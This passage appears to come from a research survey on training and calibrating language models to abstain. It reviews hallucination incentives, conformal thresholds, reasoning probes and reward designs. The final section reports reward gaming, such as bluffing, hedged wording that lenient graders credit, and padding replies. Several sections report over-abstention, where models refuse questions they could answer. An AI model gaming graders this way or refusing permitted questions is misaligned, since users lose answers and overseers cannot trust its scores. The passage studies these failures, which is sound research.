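These results concern what a learner can guarantee, while a separate line of theory examines what the training and testing of language models reward. In a 2025 paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai and colleagues consider tests that mark answers right or wrong, with no penalty for errors. Abstaining on such a test is never optimal, whatever the test-taker believes about the answers, because some answer has at least a small chance of being correct.

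They imagine two models that differ only in that the second guesses wherever the first admits uncertainty. Suppose the first answers 70 of 100 questions, all correctly, and the second also guesses on the other 30 and gets 6 right. The second scores 76 to the first's 70, but it makes 24 false statements while the first makes none. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy ranks the second model higher.

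"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. The paper argues that adding more tests for hallucination will not help much while the main tests reward guessing.

The proposed remedy is to change the main tests so that each question's instructions state the penalty for a wrong answer. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is Chow's rule with the threshold stated first, and thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. Earlier hallucination tests also had penalties but mostly left them out of the instructions. Developers then have to guess how cautious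 a model should be, and no imperfect model is best for every penalty. Stating the penalty lets one model adjust its caution to each question. Testers can then vary t and compare accuracy and errors at each level.

Stating a condition in the prompt is not enough to make an untrained model follow it. The chatbot in the birthday example gave three wrong dates even though the prompt had asked for a date only if it knew.

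Most people who replied accept the incentive argument but question whether changing how tests are scored would be enough. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to the rewards used in training. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models trained on their ratings learn the same preference. Using language models as judges makes the problem worse. Correcting a benchmark would not change these rewards. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that three categories are crude, since they treat all errors as equally bad. They also note that access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because a right-or-wrong test still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

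Getting from a scoring rule to a trained model is a harder problem. The proof describes a test-taker that maximises its expected score, and the supporting evidence is a survey of grading methods, not an experiment in which new grading changed how developers trained their models. A better rule also does not ensure better behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that gradient training comes close to Chow's rule if every prompt has its own adjustable parameter and the KL penalty is weak, but that it can drift toward refusing everything when prompts share parameters in certain ways.

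### Facts that appear only once

The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, creates a different pressure. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Their example is a sentence about someone who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. They prove that, with high probability,

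hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms,

even if the training text contains no errors.

The argument starts from a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is close to the chance that the next fact will be new. If 20% of the facts in the training text appear once, about 20% of the facts in further text of the same kind would be new. A model that matches the statistics of such text must therefore give about 20% of its probability to claims it has not seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

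One of the "small terms" in the 2023 bound is 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible false ones. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for every right one, this comes to 0.82, and the bound is uninformative. The 2025 paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech repairs this and adds prompts and "I don't know" responses. It proves that, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

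where s is the share of the N training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and δ is the miscalibration. For 100 million birthday examples with s = 0.2, the bound is about 18% minus δ. The paper also constructs a calibrated model that errs on at most about 20%, so little room for improvement remains.

The evidence partly fits Kalai and Vempala's theorem. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies in which models fabricated more about concepts that were rarer in their training text. But Kalai and Vempala point out that article titles usually appear many times, so their theorem gives no reason for models to invent references. Models have invented them anyway, perhaps because their capacity is limited.

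In this theorem, "calibrated" means roughly that pieces of information the model generates with a given probability also occur at that rate in natural text. A model that says "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday uses the phrase far more often than its training text does. It is therefore miscalibrated, so δ is large and the theorem does not rule out a model like this that makes no errors. As an example of such a model, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers from a fixed database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise outputs "I don't know". They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned.

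A language model that abstains is therefore no longer calibrated as a model of text, but its stated confidence can still match how often it is right, which is what calibration usually means.

Like the argument about grading, the theorem is about what the training objective favors. It does not predict how often a particular model will hallucinate or whether fine-tuning will teach it to abstain on the right questions.

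### Calibrating a threshold on past questions

A developer who wants a guarantee for a language model can add an abstention rule without changing the model's parameters. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues do this with conformal methods, which use questions with known answers to choose a threshold. Their system generates a main answer and ten more samples. The same model then judges how many of the samples agree with the main answer, and this count is the confidence score. The system abstains if the score is below the threshold.

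To set the threshold, the developer first chooses α, the largest acceptable share of questions that get a wrong answer. With n calibration questions, the rule selects the lowest threshold that satisfies

(number of wrong answers + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next question as another wrong answer. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the system may give at most four wrong answers on the calibration set. Suppose the results are as follows (the numbers are invented).

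| Score | Questions | Wrong if answered | Wrong at this score or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 0–6 | 26 | 18 | 25 |

The threshold is 8. The system answers 65 of the 99 questions, or 66%, and gets four wrong. With fewer than 19 calibration questions, it would have to abstain on everything, because even zero errors would not satisfy the rule.

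The expected share of new questions that get a wrong answer is then at most 5%. This holds however poor the score is, because a useless score only leads to more abstentions. The developer needs no hypothesis class, version space or distance. The one essential assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the new question and the calibration questions were equally likely to come in any order. Trivia questions therefore cannot calibrate a system that answers patients' questions, and a threshold set on last year's questions may fail if users have changed what they ask. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues rejected conformal prediction for highly capable systems for this reason, and because a 5% error rate is far too high when one error could be a disaster.

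The 5% is also a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. In the example, 6% of the answers given are wrong. If a system with the same guarantee answered only 10% of questions, half of its answers could be wrong.

Finally, the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give a formula for the error bound that a single set provides. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.05, the developer can be 95% sure only that the error rate is below about 16%. With 3,200 questions, this bound falls to about 7%.

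One test of the method used a Gemini Pro model on reasoning problems about time, some with long answers. With α = 0.1 and 3,200 calibration questions, the model had an error rate of 8.2% and abstained on 12% of questions when it used one version of the agreement score. When it used a score based on the probability of the answer's text, its error rate was 8.4%, but it abstained on 22%. The better score therefore let the model answer more questions, while calibration limited errors with both scores. On trivia questions with short answers, the two kinds of score performed about equally well.

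A language model measured those errors by judging whether long answers matched the correct ones, with a cut-off chosen by checking 100 cases by hand. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculate that the measured error rate could be up to 5 percentage points too low on average, so the true rate for the reported 8.2% might be as high as 13%, above the 10% target.

### Abandoning a line of reasoning midway

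Reasoning models write long solutions, which often go wrong well before they end. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lets the model abstain at any point in its solution. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed reward r. The value V of a partial solution is the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues. Under the paper's rule, the model abstains as soon as V falls below r.

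They prove that this rule never has a lower expected reward than letting the model finish every solution, and does strictly better if the model can reach any point where V is below r. This is because the rule replaces a continuation worth less than r with r wherever it intervenes, and leaves every other solution unchanged. The rule is also at least as good as deciding from V before the solution starts.

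The rule can do worse than waiting. Suppose r = 0.3 and the model is trying an approach that has a 25% chance of working, which the next few lines will reveal. The rule stops and earns 0.3. Waiting for those lines before deciding would earn an expected 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475. Davidov and colleagues' theorem includes a correction for solutions that would have recovered in this way. They prove that the rule is the best possible only if the underlying model already achieves the highest possible accuracy without abstaining.

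All of these proofs assume that V is known exactly. In practice, Davidov and colleagues estimate it with a probe, a small network that takes the language model's internal state as input. They generate complete solutions, label each one correct or incorrect, and train the probe to predict that label from every point in the solution. This recovers the true V if the probe can represent it, so the method still relies on a narrower form of the realizability assumption.

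The method was tested on two small models, Phi-3-mini and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for mathematics. The comparison below uses OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Each system abstained on 90% of the problems, and the accuracy shown is for the 10% it answered.

| Model | Accuracy without abstention | Best competing method | Stopping midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
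| Qwen2.5-Math | 43% | 75% | 91% |

The competing methods allowed abstention only before the solution began or at one fixed point in it. On easier school problems, where both models start at 87–88% accuracy, stopping midway raised accuracy to 92% while abstaining on only 10% of problems.

The gains on hard problems come with a large loss of coverage. Out of 1,000 competition problems, the Qwen model would solve about 430 if it answered them all. At 90% abstention it answers 100 and gets 91 right, so it withholds some 340 correct solutions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on r, the usefulness of whatever happens after an abstention, such as passing the problem to a person or a stronger model.

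A probe trained on one of the two problem sets worked nearly as well on the other, which suggests that it learned more than the quirks of one dataset. But both sets consist of mathematics problems with checkable answers, and the test did not cover open-ended questions or agents that act. If a developer only wants a particular abstention rate, imperfect estimates of V matter less, because the probe only has to rank solutions correctly. To limit wrong answers instead, the developer could use the probe's lowest value during a solution as the confidence score and set the threshold with the conformal rule. The resulting guarantee would not depend on the probe's accuracy, but it would apply only to new problems that are exchangeable with the old ones.

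## Experiments that reward language models for abstaining

Calibrated thresholds and probes filter a language model's answers without changing the model. Reinforcement learning can change the model itself, but the usual kind, which rewards only correct answers, makes models less likely to abstain. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) named and measured this side effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*.

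In one experiment, four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters were trained on about 40,000 competition maths problems using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Across the four models and three sets of unanswerable questions, nine of the twelve refusal rates after training were 2% or lower.

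Correct answers earned a point and errors carried no penalty, so the reward always favored guessing. To discourage this, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only a refusal earned the point. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make these by altering real problems. In one of them, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must identify the erased number from the average of the rest. The original says that the numbers begin with 1, but the altered version omits this, so it has no unique solution. A model with ordinary training assumed that there had been 18 numbers and answered 37, while one trained on the mixture replied that it did not know.

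The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model refused after ordinary training and after training on the mixture.

| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

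The smallest model learned to refuse only when 30% of the problems in its training mixture were unanswerable. Training on the 10% mixture usually lowered accuracy on solvable maths problems by 5 percentage points or less, and by at most 10. Larger shares of unanswerable problems lowered accuracy more. When half the problems were unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy fell from 36% to 25%.

This remedy teaches a model to spot flawed problems but not to recognise its own limits, because "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earn nothing on a sound problem that the model cannot solve.

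### Making wrong answers cost something

To learn its own limits, a model needs training that depends on what it can answer. R-Tuning (2024), the supervised precursor to the reinforcement learning experiments, replaces the labels of questions the model gets wrong with "I don't know" and then trains the model on the relabeled questions.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so the error penalty is 1 and Chow's threshold is 0.5. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and a second language model graded the answers. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG's test questions, with access to retrieved documents.

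| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Supervised, always answering | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 51% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Reinforcement learning, ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which differ only in the reward. Per 100 questions, the ternary reward led to about 4 fewer correct answers and about 20 fewer wrong ones. Comparing against the untrained model makes the results look better, because training also improved the model's use of the documents. Without documents, the share of correct answers fell from 40.1% to 38.7%, and the share of wrong ones fell from 44.5% to 16.3%.

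Wei and colleagues also tried a reward that used more information. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was correct. Abstaining on a marked question earned 1 instead of 0. This reward did slightly worse than the plain ternary reward, and they attribute the difference to the marks staying fixed while the model went on learning.

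The grader mattered as much as the reward. When a simple rule-based checker replaced the language model as grader, the trained model abstained on 96% of questions and got none right. With the same ternary reward, a model can therefore learn to abstain selectively or to abstain on almost everything.

### How much should an abstention earn?

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being correct exceeds (1 + r)/2. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, with different values of r. The training set had about 8,000 questions from medical entrance exams, each with four possible answers and an added "I don't know" option. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of correct answers,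 wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with the option | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

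Granite went from rarely abstaining to mostly abstaining as the reward for abstaining rose from −0.25 to 0. This is roughly what Chow's rule predicts for a model that is right about half the time and whose confidence barely distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Such a model should answer every question when the break-even probability is below its average accuracy and none when it is above. Qwen's abstention rate changed more gradually.

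Jha and colleagues highlight the last Qwen result, in which the trained model answered 10.3% of questions wrongly, compared with 32.5% for an untrained model without the extra option. But offering the untrained model that option had already reduced wrong answers to 27.3%. Training then reduced both wrong and correct answers by about 17 per 100 questions. This is an improvement if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good, but if the two are equal, training gave no net benefit. The test had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could be off by as much as 10 points.

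Wei and colleagues ran a smaller sweep on CRAG, and the results fit Chow's rule fairly well. Raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers and 1.1 correct ones per 100 questions. Raising it to 0.5 removed another 3.6 wrong answers and 6.1 correct ones. The second change moves the break-even probability from 50% to 75%, so the additional abstentions should fall on questions the model would get right between half and three quarters of the time, and about 63% of them did replace correct answers. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward, but they score each model by correct minus wrong answers, which is what a reward of 0 optimises. If they had subtracted three points for each wrong answer instead of one, the model trained with 0.5 would have scored higher.

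On open-ended maths problems, abstentions were too rare to reinforce. The untrained Granite model said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time, and reinforcement learning with r = −0.25 produced a model that never said it and got 66% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues then added a supervised stage in which they changed a random 30% of the answers to "I don't know". After further reinforcement learning, the model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. They describe this as halving the errors of the untrained model, which got 54% wrong. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, though, it gave 31 fewer correct answers and 8 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Choosing which answers to change by R-Tuning's method instead of at random gave worse results, with 21% right and 34% wrong.

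### Tying the reward to the question's difficulty

A fixed reward for abstaining looks crude, since abstention is more appropriate on questions that the model usually gets wrong. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use the samples that GRPO already draws to estimate difficulty. Let p be the share of correct answers among the samples that attempt the question. Abstaining avoids an expected loss of (1 − p) × 1 and forgoes an expected gain of p × 1, so they set its value at

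(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

If every attempt fails (p = 0), abstaining is worth 1 because it avoids a certain loss of one point. If half succeed, abstaining is worth 0, as under the ordinary ternary reward, because the loss avoided and the gain forgone cancel out. If all succeed, abstaining is worth −1 because it gives up a certain gain of one point.

Using this value directly as the reward also changes the advantages of the group's other samples. Take a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, so that p = 1/6 and abstaining is worth about 0.67. Under the ordinary reward, the correct answer has an advantage of 2.12. The higher reward for abstaining raises the group's mean and standard deviation, which lowers that advantage to 1.54. The model then learns less from its rare successes on hard questions. When Pan and colleagues used this reward, average accuracy fell by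 0.76 points.

TIAR avoids this by computing advantages with the ordinary ternary reward and then adding 1 − 2p only to the advantages of abstentions. In the example, each abstention's advantage rises from 0.71 to 1.37, while the correct answer's stays at 2.12.

TIAR had only a small benefit over the ordinary ternary reward. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on *AbstentionBench*. They report F1, which combines precision and recall for abstention. With Llama, TIAR beat the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If the two rewards were equally likely to win on each dataset, TIAR would win at least 17 more than a third of the time. On questions with false premises, both versions abstained in 46.7% of the cases where they should have. On unanswerable word problems, the TIAR version abstained less often, at 63.8% against 65.5%. Each result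 comes from a single training run.

TIAR's value for abstaining should make little difference. A model with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average by answering, so abstaining is better by 1 − 2p under the ordinary reward and by 2(1 − 2p) with TIAR's value. The incentive doubles but still changes sign at p = 0.5, so the model should abstain on the same questions. Pan and colleagues argue that the fixed reward treats all questions as equally difficult, but GRPO's comparison within each group already adjusts for difficulty. Wei and colleagues saw this during training, when abstention became more common in groups with no correct answer and less common in groups with at least one.

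### Rewarding a useful explanation

"I don't know" is not much help to a user who has left out a necessary detail. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reward a model both for abstaining and for saying what is missing. In one of their examples, the user asks for x² + y but defines only x. A good response abstains and points out that y is undefined.

On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns a reward of 0.3, and correctly explaining the problem earns another 0.7. A small language model checks the explanation against a reference. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns −1.

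The penalty for abstaining on answerable questions is meant to prevent needless refusals, but it also penalizes a model for admitting that it cannot solve a sound problem, so the model does better to guess. If the model can always explain what is missing, abstaining raises its expected reward only when its confidence that the question is flawed exceeds a threshold between 50% and 67%, depending on how likely it is to solve a sound version.

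Liang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They first trained it on 4,600 worked examples and then applied GRPO to maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On their own test, the results were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct | 48.8% | 57.2% |
| Answerable: wrong | 32.4% | 22.4% |
| Answerable: abstained | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Unanswerable: abstained | 9.4% | 68.1% |
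| Unanswerable: abstained and explained correctly | 0.6% | 55.1% |

Much of this improvement does not require reinforcement learning. With five worked examples in the prompt, the untrained model abstained on 59.2% of unanswerable questions and explained 44.4% correctly, although it also abstained on 23.2% of answerable ones. The share of correct explanations was still 50.2% when training omitted the reward for explanations, but only 8.5% when it omitted the initial supervised stage.

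### Stopping when information is missing

Reasoning models often notice that a question lacks information but keep working on it anyway. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that models identified the gap within about the first quarter of their reasoning. The four models they later trained wrote an average of 1,261 tokens (words or parts of words) for unanswerable questions and 1,055 for answerable ones. In a parallel experiment, 83 people spent about the same time on both kinds of question.

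Their reward, called SURE, charges the model for reasoning past the point where it first notes missing information. If the reasoning has n sentences and the first such note is in sentence k, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

Accuracy is 1 if the model correctly answers an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The last term is zero if the reasoning never mentions missing information. Suppose the reasoning mentions missing information in sentence 10 and continues to sentence 40 before the model correctly abstains. The reward is 0.625, compared with about 0.92 if the reasoning stops at sentence 12.

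Tsvilodub and colleagues trained three models with about 4 billion parameters each and one with 8 billion. Recall on unanswerable questions rose by 17.5 percentage points on average, accuracy on answerable ones fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. An ordinary length penalty shortened the reasoning more but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

Rewarding accuracy alone was enough to teach models to abstain. On *AbstentionBench* questions that were subjective or had false premises, the 4-billion-parameter models' abstention recall was 46% before training, 61% with SURE and 73% with the accuracy-only reward. On answerable questions of the same type, accuracy rose from 64% to 66% with SURE but fell to 56% with the accuracy-only reward. Models trained with SURE's efficiency term therefore abstained less and answered more accurately than those trained without it.

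### Do the models abstain where they are ignorant?

Shi, Liang, Tsvilodub and their colleagues label questions as answerable or unanswerable for everyone, so a model can succeed without knowing anything about its own abilities. Only Wei, Pan, Jha and their colleagues use rewards that make abstaining worthwhile when a question has an answer the model doesn't know.

Of these experiments, Wei and colleagues' provides the best evidence of selective abstention. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, their model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%, while models trained only for accuracy were wrong nearly every time. Results on this subset can't show whether the model abstains needlessly, because it would have got almost none of these questions right anyway. On the full test set, which is more informative, wrong answers fell much more than correct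 ones. But totals can still hide needless abstention, since a model might decline 10 questions it used to get right and learn to answer 10 others correctly, leaving its accuracy unchanged.

The same training was less selective on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. On CRAG without documents, the share of wrong answers fell from 48.1% to 8.7%, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 30.6% to 24.9%, a loss of almost a fifth. After training, the model abstained on two thirds of the questions.

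Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, report less encouraging results for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-14B to follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt, with a matching error penalty. They compared four versions of the training, running each three times, and found no consistent gain from grouping more samples together, practising each question at several thresholds or matching the reward to the stated threshold. Each run used only 504 training questions, so more training might have helped.

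A separate selector worked better. Terven and colleagues left the original model unchanged and trained an additional component to judge whether its answers were correct. The baseline was the original model's own estimate that its answer was true, calibrated on 500 questions. On trivia questions, averaged over two demanding thresholds, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. The trained selector therefore made better use of the available information about correctness than the calibrated baseline did.

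When training labels only distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, the model does worse on the answerable ones. Liang and colleagues' model got 67.5% of answerable questions right and abstained on 0.5% when they trained it without unanswerable questions. When they included unanswerable questions, it got 57.2% of the answerable ones right and abstained on 20.4%. Removing the penalty for needless abstention raised the abstention rate on answerable questions to 36.2%.

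Tsvilodub and colleagues report a small average loss on answerable questions, but some of their figures for school maths suggest a larger one. Partway through training with SURE, the three smaller models got 92–95% of answerable problems right. By the end they got 72–76% right. Over the same period, recall on unanswerable problems rose by about 5 points for two of the models and fell by 4 for the third. Stopping early would have been better for all three unless missed abstentions were very harmful.

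### Questions unlike those in training

Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG and tested on three other sets of factual questions. When given documents, Llama gave fewer wrong answers on HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts. Its wrong answers fell from 49.0% to 14.9%, and its correct answers rose from 44.6% to 52.3%. Results were less favourable on harder questions without documents. On MuSiQue, which requires longer chains of facts, Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 7.9% to 3.6%.

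School maths is a bigger change of subject. The model trained by R-Tuning abstained on 91.3% of these problems and got 2.4% right, whereas the untrained model had got 83.0% right. The model trained with the ternary reward got 84.6% right, abstained on 2.7% and got 12.7% wrong. Learning to abstain on factual questions did not make it worse at maths, which is an important advantage over R-Tuning. But it gave a wrong answer almost five times as often as it abstained, so this result is stronger evidence that it did not over-abstain on maths than that it learned to abstain there when it should.

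Shi and colleagues report the most striking evidence of transfer. Training on maths problems raised one model's refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions from 9% to 99%. They conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but a simpler explanation is that the models learned to refuse anything that did not look like a solvable maths problem. The results fit both explanations because all of the answerable test questions were maths. Adding a few hundred ordinary factual questions with known answers would have distinguished between the two.

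Liang and colleagues included answerable questions in one of their tests on unfamiliar data. In that test, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, while needless abstention rose from 15.3% to 16.8%. The training did transfer, but the 10-point gain is far smaller than the gain of nearly 59 points on their own test, which they built largely from the same sources and by the same procedure as the supervised training examples.

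Similar training and test questions make it hard to know what a model has learned. When one program creates all the unanswerable questions by deleting a number or replacing it with a vague phrase, a model can score well by recognising signs of editing. Taylor and colleagues' tank classifier had the same problem, because it measured brightness instead of detecting tanks. Shi and colleagues partly rule this out, because their models also refused to answer most of a set of word problems that people had labelled unanswerable. Tsvilodub and colleagues drew their training and test questions from the same two benchmarks, so their average gain is weak evidence of how models would handle new kinds of missing information.

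A model can also learn the proportion of unanswerable questions in its training data. About 60% of the questions in SURE's training were unanswerable, and a model that has learned this proportion will judge too many questions unanswerable if only 5% of users' questions are. A test with a similar proportion to the training data won't reveal the problem, because the same bias raises the model's score.

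A good internal signal may still come with a cutoff that doesn't suit new data. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) describes probes trained on labels rather than rewards to recognise questions a model cannot answer. On an unfamiliar dataset, one probe's scores still ranked a random answerable question and a random unanswerable one in the right order about 93% of the time. The loss in performance came from the answers themselves and from the fixed rule for turning scores into decisions. Another probe did worse on new data than a calibrated prompt with no training, scoring 0.744 against 0.784. Terven and colleagues had a similar problem with their selector, which they trained and calibrated on trivia. When they applied it unchanged to questions people had typed into Google, it scored worse than if it had always abstained.

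In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on questions whose answers depend on time, rewarding them for replying "No Answer" when appropriate. In one example, GPT-4o was asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967 and named Pierre Fabre, although she had no husband in those years. Reinforcement learning raised correct abstention by 20% over supervised training alone, but the researchers warn that it can also make models overconfident, and they found it difficult to choose a good reward and a good mix of questions.

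The same difficulty affects agents that search for information before answering. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) added unanswerable questions to their training. Agents that went straight into reinforcement learning refused too often, on up to 52.2% of questions, while agents that began with supervised training stayed overconfident despite the added questions. Supervised training on examples of refusal did little better, with refusal rates staying at 10–13% whether refusals made up 10% or 30% of the examples.

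## How rewards for abstention fail or get gamed

A model may abstain on every question because its reward favors doing so, or it may abstain even though it would score higher by answering selectively. Lowering the penalty for errors fixes the problem in the first case, but in the second, changing the penalty may no longer have any effect. Training can also teach a model to hide its ignorance by bluffing or by answering so vaguely that a lenient grader gives it credit.

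| Outcome | Does it earn the highest score? | Is it gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket abstention that the reward makes best | Yes | Only if the reward leaves out what the designer wanted |
| Abstention collapse: blanket abstention although selective answering would score more | No | No |
| Bluffing: giving a confident verdict because it pays | Yes, if honest attempts pay less | Yes |
| Vague wording that a lenient grader credits | Yes | Yes |

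A model games a reward when it scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jha and colleagues' smaller model abstained on everything, but it wasn't gaming its reward, because abstaining was its best policy.

### Rewards that overlook the answer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words but ignored whether the answer was right. On 320 test questions, the share of replies with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%, and accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. The model was right on 66% of the 35 or so questions it still answered, compared with 56% of those it answered before training, but 35 answers are too few to show whether its legal ability had changed.

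Sahoo and Shenk prove that never committing to an answer is optimal under such a reward if long legal text earns the same with or without a verdict. But long text that ends in a verdict is then also optimal, so the proof alone does not explain the missing verdicts. The reward kept rising with length past the 256-token limit on replies. Replies grew until they reached the limit, which cut off the last line, where the verdict belonged. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet tell whether the model learned to avoid verdicts or ran out of room.

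Models can also exploit lenient grading by hedging. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. A model that is 50% sure a treaty dates from 1912 would average −1.5 points by answering "1912". It could instead write "possibly 1912, though sources differ". If the grader marks this as correct when the date is right and as an abstention when it is wrong, the model averages 0.5 points. The hedged answer is never penalized, so the model has no reason to commit or to abstain.

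There is little direct evidence that models game rewards for abstention, but they do exploit loose grading in similar ways. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a reward that counted every supported claim in a reply and gave little weight to relevance. Models trained with it padded their replies with supported but irrelevant claims. Judges also differ in strictness, and an open model graded one of the test sets more leniently than GPT-4o did.

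A grader that is too strict has the opposite effect. At λ = 1, a model that is right 60% of the time gains 0.2 points per answer on average. If the grader rejects a third of its correct answers, its apparent success rate falls to 40%, and it loses 0.2 points per answer instead. This may be why Wei and colleagues' model abstained on 96% of questions when a rule-based checker graded it. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports a related problem with language models as judges. Doubts that the judges share turn into refusals in the trained model, even when a jury of judges does the grading.

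### How a model stops answering questions it gets right

Abstention collapse can occur even when the grading is perfect. Suppose a model faces 80 hard questions, which it gets right 25% of the time, and 20 easy ones, which it gets right 95% of the time. The error penalty is 4.5, so Chow's threshold is 0.82. Answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725. The best of three possible policies is therefore to answer only the easy questions, which scores 14.5, compared with 0 for abstaining on everything and −235.5 for answering everything.

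Che and colleagues show why training may not find it. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question and v = log(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds, with v₀ the value before training. Let m be the average score for answering. Training with a KL penalty of strength β pushes v by an amount proportional to

p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

This would work well if each question had its own v. The bracket is zero at v = v₀ + m/β, so with a small β the model would end up answering when m is positive and abstaining when it is negative.

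In a language model, questions share parameters. The hard questions push the shared tendency to answer down with a total force of 250, while the easy ones push it up with a force of only 14.5, so the model becomes less likely to answer any question. As the probability of answering, p, falls, the factor p(1 − p) shrinks from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.01 and 0.0001 at p = 0.0001. By the time the model has stopped losing points on hard questions, almost no force remains to make it answer the easy ones again.

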